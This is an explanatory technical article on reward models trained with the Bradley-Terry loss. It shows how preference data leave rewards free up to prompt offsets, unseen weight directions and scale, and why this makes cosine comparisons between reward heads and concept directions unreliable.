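# Comparing the internal directions of reward models when preference data fix rewards only up to shift and scale

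## What a reward model computes and why its weights get compared

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers train it on human judgements so that the response people prefer gets the higher reward. They then use it to score responses written by a large language model, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model does the scoring because people could not read every response. If it rewards something by mistake, the language model tends to learn it, so researchers want to know what a given reward model rewards. One place they look is a list of a few thousand numbers at the end of the network.

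### From language model to reward model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, divide such a model into two parts. The backbone, usually a transformer network, turns a sequence of tokens into a hidden vector, a long list of numbers. The unembedding matrix turns the hidden vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

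To make a reward model, developers keep the pretrained backbone and replace the unembedding matrix with a single row of weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the default design. The prompt and the response go through the backbone as one text, and the backbone produces a hidden vector at every token. The code keeps only the vector at the last real token, often an end-of-sequence marker, and skips the padding that fills up shorter texts in a batch. Since the backbone processes text from left to right, the last position is the only one that can draw on the whole response. One linear layer then turns this vector h into the reward:

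r = w·h + b

This layer is the reward head. Its weight vector w has one weight for each entry of h, and its bias b is a single number. Razin and colleagues leave b out, while Nadaf (2026) includes it in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models. Transformers rescale the hidden vector in a last normalisation step, and h here means the vector after that step, which the weights multiply.

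Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model, is a typical example. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), its developers trained it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with about eight billion parameters, on 80,000 preference pairs. InternLM2-7B-Reward, a model of similar size, was trained on more than 2.4 million pairs. The Skywork model's hidden vector has 4,096 entries, so the head contains roughly one in two million of the model's parameters.

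Training usually adjusts the backbone and the head together. Some researchers freeze the backbone and train only the head, which takes far less compute. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong results from this approach, using a linear head on a frozen model of images and text.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The training data consist of prompts, each with a chosen response and a rejected one. Neither response comes with a score, so developers need an assumption that connects rewards to choices. Nearly all use the Bradley-Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 with a "playing strength" for each competitor, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each item i has a positive strength p_i and beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j), so an item of strength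 3 beats an item of strength 1 with probability 3/4.

Strengths must be positive and rewards can be any number, so one writes p_i = exp(r_i). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_i) then gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the reward gap r_i − r_j enters. Rewards of 3 and 2 predict the same choice as rewards of 103 and 102.

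The loss for one pair is −ln σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's. The loss falls as the model gives the human choice a higher probability.

| Reward gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability of the human choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Training averages this loss over all pairs and adjusts the weights step by step to lower it. The loss falls as the gap grows, at a rate of 1 − σ(gap). This rate scales each pair's effect on the weights, and it is 0.88 for a gap of −2 but only 0.12 for a gap of 2. Lambert notes that developers mostly make only one pass through the data because further passes risk overfitting.

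A linear head simplifies the loss. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward gap as w·(h_chosen − h_rejected), the dot product of the head's weight vector with the difference between the two responses' hidden vectors. The bias cancels because it is added to both rewards. When the backbone is fixed, training the head is therefore ordinary logistic regression on these difference vectors, without an intercept.

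The assumption places every response on one scale, so no set of rewards can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Fang and colleagues discuss this limitation, which affects how well rewards describe people. The comparisons below take the reward as given and concern what its weights mean.

### The arithmetic of comparing vectors

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. For w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), it is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10, which would be the reward if the bias were zero.

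A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, so w has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), that is 24 / (5×5) = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Doubling either vector doesn't change the cosine. The raw cosine is the cosine computed from the coordinates as the model stores them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a raw cosine of about 0.016 in size (one divided by the square root of 4,096), so a cosine of 0.3 between two vectors in a large model can look like a meaningful similarity.

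The variance of a list of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. If one head gives reward gaps of 2, 4, 4 and 6 on four response pairs, the mean is 4 and the variance is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 2. If a second head gives gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 5 on the same pairs, its mean is 3 and its variance is 2.5. The covariance is the average product of the two heads' deviations from their means, which is ((−2)(−2) + 0×(−1) + 0×1 + 2×2) / 4 = 2. It is positive because the heads' gaps tend to be large on the same pairs. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation, 2 / √5 ≈ 0.89. Correlation, like cosine, ranges from −1 to 1.

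The covariance matrix of a set of vectors is a table with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. Luo and colleagues compute one for difference vectors. For a backbone with 2,048 hidden entries, the table has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns.

### What people compare, and what for

Researchers usually compare reward models by benchmark accuracy, which can hide how the models differ. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs in which one response had a planted flaw. Two of them had nearly the same overall accuracy, with InternLM2-reward (1.8 billion parameters) scoring the sound response higher in 70% of pairs and RM-Mistral (7 billion) in 71%. But when the flawed response flattered the user or dropped needed caveats, InternLM2-reward was right in 63% of pairs and RM-Mistral in 79%. When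 polished writing covered up errors, InternLM2-reward did better, with 79% against RM-Mistral's 72%. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* also warns that similar scores can conceal different specialisations. Comparing weight vectors could show such differences directly, without a new test set for each suspected weakness.

Reward models are easiest to compare when their heads share one backbone, because their weight vectors then multiply the same h. Researchers compare these weights to learn whether two sets of preferences, or two training runs on the same preferences, produced the same result. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share a frozen Gemma-2B-IT backbone and the same training data. The variance of the ten models' rewards for the same response ranged from 3 to 14. These are variances of single rewards, not of the differences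 in reward between responses, so they don't show whether the ten heads disagree about which response is better.

Luo and colleagues go further and treat w itself as the preference. They describe a preference as a direction in activation space, and the distance between two such vectors as a natural way to compare preferences. They obtained many heads at once by applying principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, to difference vectors from a dataset of 550,000 pairs. On a Gemma reward model, one of these heads picked the right response in 96% of comparisons about humour, compared with 69% for a conventionally trained head. The method makes all its directions perpendicular, so the raw cosine between heads 9 and 26 is exactly 0, yet they tie for the best accuracy on user-friendliness, at 79.8%. The tie does not prove that they rank the same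 pairs correctly, but it gives some reason to doubt that a cosine of 0 means unrelated preferences.

People also compare the heads of separately trained models to find out whether two developers' models learned the same values, or how much of a reward model comes from the underlying language model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how models rank responses to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings all correlate positively but vary considerably, and the models seem to inherit peculiar biases from their base models. The scales of the rewards also differ. In Nadaf's tests, the average size of the reward gap was between 4.5 and 9.4 for the Skywork model and between 0.02 and 0.10 for ArmoRM, another openly available model. Both models' hidden vectors have 4,096 entries, so one can compute a cosine between their weight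 vectors, but the equal length doesn't show that entry 17 of one hidden vector has anything to do with entry 17 of the other.

The remaining comparison is between a head and a concept direction, a vector that researchers take to represent some property of a response, such as length or agreement with the user. They often compute it as a difference of mean activations, subtracting the average hidden vector of responses that lack the property from the average for responses that have it. A positive cosine between this vector and w is supposed to show that the model rewards the property. Nadaf reports cosines for six concepts on the Skywork model, from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea by subtracting such directions from the head to make the model harder to fool.

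### Reward models with no single weight vector

None of this applies to an implicit reward model, which has no reward head at all. Razin and colleagues contrast it with the explicit kind described so far. An implicit reward model is a language model π whose own probabilities supply the reward:

r = β ln( π(response | prompt) / π_ref(response | prompt) ),

where π_ref is a reference model, normally the language model before this training, and β is a fixed positive number. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response four times as probable, its reward is 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14. Developers can train both kinds from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. But the implicit reward adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens of the response, and each of them passes through the full unembedding matrix, so there is no w to extract.

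The choice also affects behaviour. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from six language models of one to eight billion parameters. Implicit models did worse when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, which the researchers attributed to a heavier reliance on the particular tokens in a response. On mathematics and code, far from the training data, they did as well or better. Implicit models don't seem to need to generate good responses in order to judge them. In an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start, the implicit model told valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy but never generated a valid one. A newer design asks a language model whether the response is good and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward.

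Some models have a nonlinear head. *BaseReward* (2025), on reward models for images and text, found that a head with two layers and a nonlinear function did best and a single linear layer did worst. The effect of a small change in h then depends on the current value of h, so no single direction describes the head.

ArmoRM effectively has a different weight vector for each prompt. Its head computes 19 scores, one per objective, and a gate (a small network that takes in the prompt) mixes them with 19 weights that sum to one. Nadaf's library provides the plain average of the 19 objectives' vectors as an approximation. The six concept directions have cosines between −0.052 and 0.080 with this average, far below the Skywork values, though part of the drop may come from the averaging.

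The remaining models, a large class, have one linear head, so anyone can extract w and compute an angle. But w is only the solution that one training run reached. Nadaf's 0.340 for agreement and the 0 between two of Luo's heads were both computed from particular vectors, and either might have been different if training had ended at another, equally good solution.

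## Which shifts in reward the preference data cannot see

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the reward gaps between responses compared in the training data, so training runs can end at different weight vectors with exactly the same loss. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which responses the model prefers. But other changes that preserve these gaps can point the weight vector in nearly the opposite direction and reverse the ranking of responses unlike those in the training data.

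### Constants and prompt offsets

In a linear head, the bias b adds the same constant to every reward. The constant cancels in the difference between any two rewards, so b gets no gradient from any preference pair and keeps its initial value.

The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Adding a prompt offset f(x), which depends only on the prompt x, to every reward r(x, y) leaves the gap between any two responses to x unchanged. A reward model could add 50 to every response to a cooking question and subtract 50 from every response to a coding question without changing any of its predictions about the training pairs. So if it gives 12 to a poem and 3 to a proof written for a different prompt, we can't conclude that it prefers the poem.

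A drawing helps to count these freedoms. Put a dot for each response to each prompt, and join two dots if the data contain a comparison between them. Statisticians call this the comparison graph. With unlimited labels for one pair, the share p of people who choose the first response fixes the gap at ln(p / (1 − p)). If 73% prefer A to B, the gap is 1, and if 62% prefer B to C, that gap is 0.5. The gap between A and C must then be 1.5, even if nobody ever compared them. Following lines in this way fixes every gap within a connected part of the graph. As Fang and colleagues state the result, a connected graph makes the scores identifiable up to one additive constant. (A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely.)

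If the graph has several disconnected parts, each part has its own free offset, because no comparison links the rewards in one part to those in another. In reward modelling, each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, so each prompt forms at least one separate part. If each of the Skywork model's 80,000 training pairs had its own prompt, the data would contain 160,000 responses, fix 80,000 gaps and leave 80,000 offsets free. A prompt with four responses, all compared with each other, has three independent gaps and one free offset. Comparing responses to two different prompts would join two parts and remove one offset, but someone would have to judge, for example, whether a poem written for one prompt is better than a proof written for another.

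All of this assumes that some set of rewards fits the data. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) shows that such rewards exist for the responses to one prompt if and only if the values of ln(p / (1 − p)) add up to zero around every closed loop in the comparison graph. In the example, 82% of people would have to prefer A to C. If only 60% did, no rewards could match all three percentages, and the fitted rewards would be a compromise. Xing shows that when preferences are weak, the compromise depends on which pairs the data contain and how often. In one constructed case, the majority is right about every pair, but the fitted rewards put the two best items in the wrong order. The derivations below assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds.

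### Directions that the pairs leave untested

The remaining freedom is in the weight vector w. For a difference vector d, the reward gap is w·d. Adding a vector v to w changes the gap by v·d, which is zero if v is at right angles to d. An unseen direction is a vector v at right angles to every difference vector in the training data, so adding any multiple of it to w leaves the training loss unchanged.

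For example, if two responses to one prompt have hidden vectors (5, 2) and (5, 1), the difference vector is (0, 1) and the first coordinate is an unseen direction. The head (0, 1) gives rewards of 2 and 1, and the head (7, 1) gives 37 and 36. Both heads score the first response 1 higher, so both predict that 73% of people will prefer it. But their raw cosine is 1 / √50 ≈ 0.14, which most readers would take to mean that the heads have little in common. The head (−7, 1) fits equally well, and its raw cosine with (7, 1) is −0.96.

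On the training pair, adding (7, 0) to the head raised both rewards by 35, so it looked like a prompt offset. For another prompt whose responses both have a first entry of 2, it would add 14 to both rewards. In general, an unseen direction v has the same v·h for all responses that the data link, so within the training set it can only produce prompt offsets.

New responses need not have that property. Suppose one has hidden vector (6, 1) and another has (5, 2). The head (0, 1) gives them rewards of 1 and 2, so the second ranks higher. The head (7, 1) gives them rewards of 43 and 37, so the first ranks higher, with a predicted probability of more than 99% that it is preferred. The unseen part of w therefore may decide the ranking of new responses, even though it has no effect on the training pairs and contains no evidence about the preferences in the data.

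### What fills the free part

The final weights must have some value along an unseen direction, and the training procedure supplies it. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write out the gradient. For one pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is −σ(−gap) d, a multiple of the difference vector. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds some multiple of a difference vector to w, and after any number of steps

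w = w₀ + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … ,

where w₀ holds the initial weights. The sum never leaves the span of the difference vectors, which is the set of all vectors one can build by scaling and adding them. Whatever w₀ contained at right angles to that span is still there at the end.

In the example, suppose that 73% of labellers really do prefer the first response and that two runs start from the random weights (0.6, −0.3) and (−0.8, 0.1). Both runs move the second weight to 1 and leave the first unchanged. They end at (0.6, 1) and (−0.8, 1), and the raw cosine between these vectors is 0.35. The data and the fitted gaps are identical, and the difference between the final weights comes entirely from the random start.

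Weight decay slowly shrinks the unseen part towards zero, because it multiplies every weight by a number just below 1 at each step and no gradient restores that part. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step multiplies the weights by 0.9999999, so a thousand steps remove about 0.01% of the unseen part. Only a much longer run or a much stronger decay would take both heads close to (0, 1).

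Unlike plain gradient descent, the widely used optimizer Adam divides the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients move nearly as far as weights with large ones. If the only difference vector is (1, 0.1), gradient descent moves w along (1, 0.1), but Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1) or the reverse. Part of this step lies along (−0.1, 1), which is the unseen direction. Adam therefore changes the unseen part of w in a way that depends on which coordinates the network happens to use.

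When developers train the backbone along with the head, the backbone can adapt to the head's random starting direction. Hong and colleagues' models started with random head weights of variance 1 / (H + 1), where H is the number of entries in the hidden vector, so the head's initial length was about 1. After training, the length was still about 1 across four random seeds for each model. They argue that the head changes little because the difference vectors are small early in training, and σ(−gap) is small later, when those vectors have grown. The length alone doesn't prove this, since a vector can turn without getting longer. But the gradient with respect to the chosen response's hidden vector is −σ(−gap) w, so training moves that hidden vector along w, whatever the direction of w. If the head does stay near its starting weights, much of its direction is random, and training has fitted the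 backbone to it.

### Weakly determined directions

With a frozen backbone and many pairs, the data leave few directions completely unconstrained. A head with 4,096 weights needs 4,096 linearly independent difference vectors to leave no direction free, and 80,000 pairs will often supply them. Fang and colleagues report a similar rank condition for Bradley-Terry models that include measured features of the items.

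Even when the condition holds, the data may determine some weights poorly. For a direction u of length 1, the information about the weight along u is the sum of p(1 − p)(u·d)² over all pairs, where p is the probability of the human choice. The standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of this sum, provided u·d doesn't vary together with the components of d along other directions. With 80,000 pairs and p(1 − p) equal to 0.2, the sum is 16,000 and the standard error 0.008 if u·d is typically about 1 in size. If u·d is typically 0.001, the sum is 0.016 and the standard error about 8, which is too large for a useful estimate because no weight in a head of total length 1 can exceed 1 in size.

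Gradient descent has the same difficulty, because its pull on the weight along u towards the best value is proportional to the same sum and so is a million times weaker in the second case. Developers usually make a single pass over the data, which leaves such a weight practically where it began. For most purposes, a weakly determined direction is therefore as uninformative as an unseen one, even though the data strictly identify the weight along it. Comparisons that weight each direction by how much responses differ along it avoid counting these directions at full value.

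Some evidence suggests that reward models have many such directions. Hong and colleagues computed an effective rank, which equals 4,096 if the hidden vectors spread evenly over 4,096 directions and 1 if they all lie along one. For a version of the Skywork model, it was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs. These figures describe single hidden vectors, and difference vectors could spread out differently. Still, the increase suggests that the benchmark responses vary along directions that hardly mattered in training.

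Hong and colleagues also trained smaller models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, treating its scores as the truth. On new prompts, one of these models' rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.705 with ArmoRM's, where 1 is perfect agreement. This fell to 0.587 when the responses also came from four language models absent from the training data. Either poorly determined weights or a backbone that had never learned the features that matter in the new responses would produce a drop like this.

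### What a shared network restricts

The count of 80,000 free offsets is based on treating every reward as a separate number, but a real reward model computes all the rewards with one network. Hong and colleagues describe this as a separate Bradley-Terry model for each prompt, with the network's parameters tying the models together.

A linear head on a frozen backbone can't choose 80,000 offsets independently, because every offset must equal v·h for a single vector v. If the difference vectors span the whole space, only v = 0 leaves the reward difference within every pair unchanged, so the rewards of a poem and a proof become comparable, apart from the bias. But they are comparable only because we assume linearity. The head learns what each coordinate is worth from pairs of poems and pairs of proofs, then applies these values to the difference between a poem and a proof, even though no person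 ever compared the two.

A trainable backbone restricts these shifts much less. It processes the prompt along with the response, so it can compute some function of the prompt and add it to the hidden vector along w. This shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally, so the loss doesn't change. Similar prompts will probably get similar offsets, because the network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, but the data don't fix the offsets' values. Sharing the network across prompts does help a great deal in estimating the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt. Most pairs have only one label, which is too few to estimate a probability, but the network pools the labels of similar pairs.

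### Reward functions that the data cannot separate

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to decide whether such ambiguity matters. It describes a data source as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns everything that unlimited data of that kind would reveal. The invariance partition of f puts two reward functions R₁ and R₂ in the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). A learning algorithm could end at any member of the group that contains the true reward function. The paper represents a use of the reward as another function, g, and the data suffice for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

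Here f gives the choice probabilities for the training pairs. Picking the better response in one of those pairs meets the condition, because every member of a group ranks the same response higher. The average reward over a collection of prompts does not meet it, because prompt offsets change the average. The raw cosine also fails whenever there is an unseen direction. In the example, the heads (0, 1) and (7, 1) belong to the same group, but their raw cosines with a concept direction (1, 0) are 0 and 0.99.

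Skalse and colleagues apply the framework to agents that move through a series of states. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward multiplied by another factor of γ, a number below 1. Their theorem on trajectory comparisons covers people who choose between whole trajectories with Bradley-Terry noise. Unlimited data of this kind determine the reward except for changes to the reward of transitions that the agent can never reach and changes called "k-initial potential shaping".

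Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a trajectory, the terms for the intermediate states cancel, and the return changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If Φ is "k-initial", meaning that it equals k at every starting state, all returns fall by k, which is the constant shift again.

A prompt corresponds to a starting state and a response to a trajectory. The theorem doesn't allow prompt offsets because it assumes that people also compare trajectories with different starting states, and these comparisons join everything into one graph. If people compared only trajectories with the same starting state, Φ could take a different value at each starting state, and the theorem would allow prompt offsets.

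Skalse and colleagues also prove that some kinds of data would remove the shift. If people reported the exact return of each trajectory, k would have to be zero. Comparisons between fragments of any length also leave no shift, because one fragment can be empty and an empty fragment has a return of zero. For a reward model, the closest equivalents would be numerical ratings or comparisons with a fixed reference response that counts as zero for every prompt. These results require unlimited data and people who choose exactly as the model assumes, and Skalse and colleagues caution that neither is realistic.

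For language models, Rafailov and colleagues derived the corresponding groups in 2023, in the paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training implicit reward models. They call two reward functions equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. They also lead to the same language model, if training maximises the reward with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference model π_ref. The best model under that objective is

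π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding f(x) to the rewards multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(f(x) / β), so it cancels.

Solving the formula for the implicit reward, β ln(π / π_ref), gives r(x, y) − β ln Z(x). This is one member of the group, with a definite offset for every prompt. For example, if β is 1 and a prompt has only two responses, each with a reference probability of one half, then rewards of 2 and 1 give ln Z = 1.62 and implicit rewards of 0.38 and −0.62. Rewards of 37 and 36 give the same implicit rewards. An explicit reward model has no built-in rule that fixes the offset, and computing Z for it would require a sum over every possible response.

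### Conventions that choose an offset

The preference data don't determine the offset, so developers set it by convention. Fang and colleagues mention two conventions from statistics: making all the scores sum to zero, or giving one chosen item a score of zero. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Before reinforcement learning, they adjusted the reward model's bias so that responses written by their labellers had an average reward of zero. This sets one constant for the whole model. It doesn't change the prompt offsets or w, so it doesn't affect any cosine.

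*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) instead centres rewards during training, by adding a small multiple of (r_chosen + r_rejected)² to the loss of each pair. This penalty is smallest when the two rewards are symmetric around zero, so it acts on each prompt's offset separately. It also changes w, because its gradient is a multiple of h_chosen + h_rejected, which generally lies outside the span of the difference vectors. In the two-dimensional example, with the gap held at 1, the penalty is zero for the head (−0.3, 1), whose rewards are 0.5 and −0.5.

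The table collects the heads from that example. All of them have a gap of 1 and the same Bradley-Terry loss.

| What determined the first weight | Head | Rewards | Raw cosine with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay over a very long run | (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| Centring penalty | (−0.3, 1) | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.96 |
| Initial weight of 0.6 | (0.6, 1) | 5 and 4 | 0.86 |
| Initial weight of −0.8 | (−0.8, 1) | −2 and −3 | 0.78 |
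| Initial weight of 7 | (7, 1) | 37 and 36 | 0.14 |

Before comparing the heads of two reward models, it helps to check whether their developers used the same convention. If one used a centring penalty and the other didn't, the angle between the heads would partly reflect that difference.

Hong and colleagues proposed batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation in 2025. It adds λ times the square of the average reward in a training batch to the loss, counting chosen and rejected responses together. This is a looser constraint than the penalty on each pair. If one prompt's rewards average +10 and another's average −10, the batch average is zero and there is no penalty, whereas the pairwise version would penalise both prompts heavily. For random batches of n pairs, the expected value of the squared average is M² + V/n, where M is the average reward in the whole dataset and V is the variance of the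 pair averages. The method therefore keeps the overall constant near zero but only weakly discourages differences between prompts.

Hong and colleagues controlled the offset to improve generalisation. They say the penalty restrains extreme rewards, and they give a gradient proportional to each response's own reward. But their formula penalises the square of the batch's average reward, so every response gets the same gradient, proportional to that average, and the penalty can't single out an extreme reward. Their measurements do show less spread in the lengths of the hidden vectors, but something else must explain this.

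They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with the 80,000 Skywork pairs. RM-Bench groups its pairs by difficulty, and the two responses in a hard pair differ only in subtle ways. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

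Accuracy on hard pairs rose by about eight points, and accuracy on easy pairs fell by almost as much. Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade because, in earlier research on RM-Bench, hard accuracy was the better predictor of how well a trained language model performs. The row for λ = 0 is the Skywork developers' published model, so some of its difference from the other rows could come from other training settings, which don't affect the trend from λ = 0.0001 to λ = 0.01.

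A pure shift can't change accuracy, since accuracy depends only on the signs of the gaps. The penalty must therefore have changed the gaps too, through the weights and the backbone, so a convention that seems to concern only the offset can also alter the learned preferences.

Hong and colleagues then used the model with λ = 0.001 to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The language model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares responses, was 9.0%, against 8.4% with the Skywork model as the reward. The average response length fell from 2,180 to 1,337.

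### When a shift matters downstream

These shifts don't affect most of RLHF. Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt depends only on the differences between their rewards. In reinforcement learning, the language model usually writes one complete response per episode and receives one reward for it, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline from that reward. Hong and colleagues used RLOO, which samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the others. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 3, the first gets 2 − 2 = 0. If 35 is added to all three rewards, it still gets 37 − 37 = 0.

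Without a baseline, a prompt offset would still not change the average update, because the updates it adds average to zero over the model's own responses. But it would make single updates much noisier. For example, an update on a response with a reward of 36 would strongly raise that response's probability, even if the alternative scored 37.

Undetected shifts cause problems when someone compares rewards across prompts or models. For instance, a rule that keeps every response with a reward above zero will accept nearly everything for some prompts and nearly nothing for others. Shifts can also change which response an ensemble ranks first. Suppose model A gives two responses rewards of 3 and 0, and model B gives them 0 and 1. If a cautious developer scores each response by the lower of its two rewards, both score 0. Subtracting 10 from all of A's rewards makes them the lower ones, so the first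 response wins. Adding 10 instead makes B's rewards the lower ones, so the second wins. Shifts alone could also account for the spread of rewards among the ten heads on a shared Gemma backbone.

The most serious case arises when a model assigns a reward at every step and episodes can differ in length. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) analyse agents whose reward model learns from comparisons between two segments of behaviour with the same number of steps. Adding a constant c to the reward at each step therefore adds the same total to both segments, so the preference probabilities don't change.

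But the shift can completely change the best behaviour. In their example, an agent in a grid receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. A route of 5 steps earns −5 and a detour of 20 steps earns −20, so the agent should take the shorter route. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes these returns to +5 and +20, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Both reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, so a learning algorithm cannot use them to identify the right one. Knox and colleagues found that in grids where episodes could end, the standard method failed catastrophically with both simulated and human preferences unless they added a workaround. If all episodes have the same length, the shift adds the same amount to every return and leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

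This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' result that potential shaping preserves the best behaviour. In a task that never ends, adding c to every step is potential shaping with Φ = −c / (1 − γ) in every state. But their definition requires Φ to be zero in states where an episode ends, which rules out a nonzero constant.

Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models treat a whole response as a single step. All episodes then have length one, so the shift is harmless. The shift matters if developers take a reward model trained on single responses and add up its scores over the turns of a conversation or the steps of a longer task. An offset of +1 per turn rewards the language model for prolonging the conversation, and an offset of −1 rewards it for finishing early. The discount factor γ is also arbitrary in this case, because comparisons between single steps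 contain no information about how much later rewards should count.

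## What fixes the scale of a reward and what leaves it free

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but multiplying every reward by a constant generally changes it. Reward scores are therefore more than ordinal, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes them that way. In its example, rewards of 3.2 and 1.7 rank the first response higher, and the paper is right that neither number is the probability that a response is correct or helpful. The Bradley-Terry model also uses the size of the gap, and it predicts that 82% of people will choose the first response when the gap is 1.5. Doubling both rewards would raise the prediction to 95%, and if 82% is correct, enough data would show that 95% is wrong.

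### A reward gap is a log-odds

Suppose that 73.1% of people prefer response A to response B, and let g be the reward gap that a model assigns to the pair. The expected loss for a randomly chosen person is

−0.731 ln σ(g) − 0.269 ln σ(−g).

| Gap | Predicted share for A | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.609 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.582 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.665 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.094 |

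The slope of this loss is σ(g) − 0.731, so the minimum lies where the predicted share, σ(g), equals the true share, 0.731. For a share p, the best gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A gap of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 2 means 7.4 to 1. Halving or doubling the right gap makes the fit worse, so in this strict sense only the shift is free. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the unit is fixed because the Bradley-Terry model assumes noise with a fixed distribution.

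For a linear head on a frozen backbone, the length of the weight vector w therefore affects the fit. The heads (0, 1) and (0, 2) have a raw cosine of 1, but on a pair with difference vector (0, 1) they predict preference shares of 73% and 88%. The cosine doesn't measure this disagreement. That is often harmless, because in practice the scale of a reward depends on several things besides what people value.

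### Unknown noise in the annotators' choices

A person's choice depends on how much better one response seems and on how erratic the person's judgement is. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, write this as a contest in which each side's performance equals a fixed value plus random noise. Call the value u the response's utility. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale b, then

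P(A beats B) = σ((u_A − u_B) / b).

Preference data determine only the utility gap divided by the noise scale, (u_A − u_B) / b, which is the reward gap that fits the choices. A utility gap of 1 with b = 1 and a utility gap of 10 with b = 10 both produce a 73% share for A, so we cannot distinguish these cases by collecting more comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model sets b to 1.

Economists met this problem long before reward models existed. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a program that fits choice models, follows Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* in explaining that the weights in such a model measure the effects of known features relative to the standard deviation of the noise, meaning everything unobserved. Conventions for setting this unit differ. Standard logit models, which include Bradley-Terry, give the noise a variance of π²/6, or about 1.6. Setting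 the variance to 1 instead would make every weight smaller by a factor of about 1.3 without changing the predictions.

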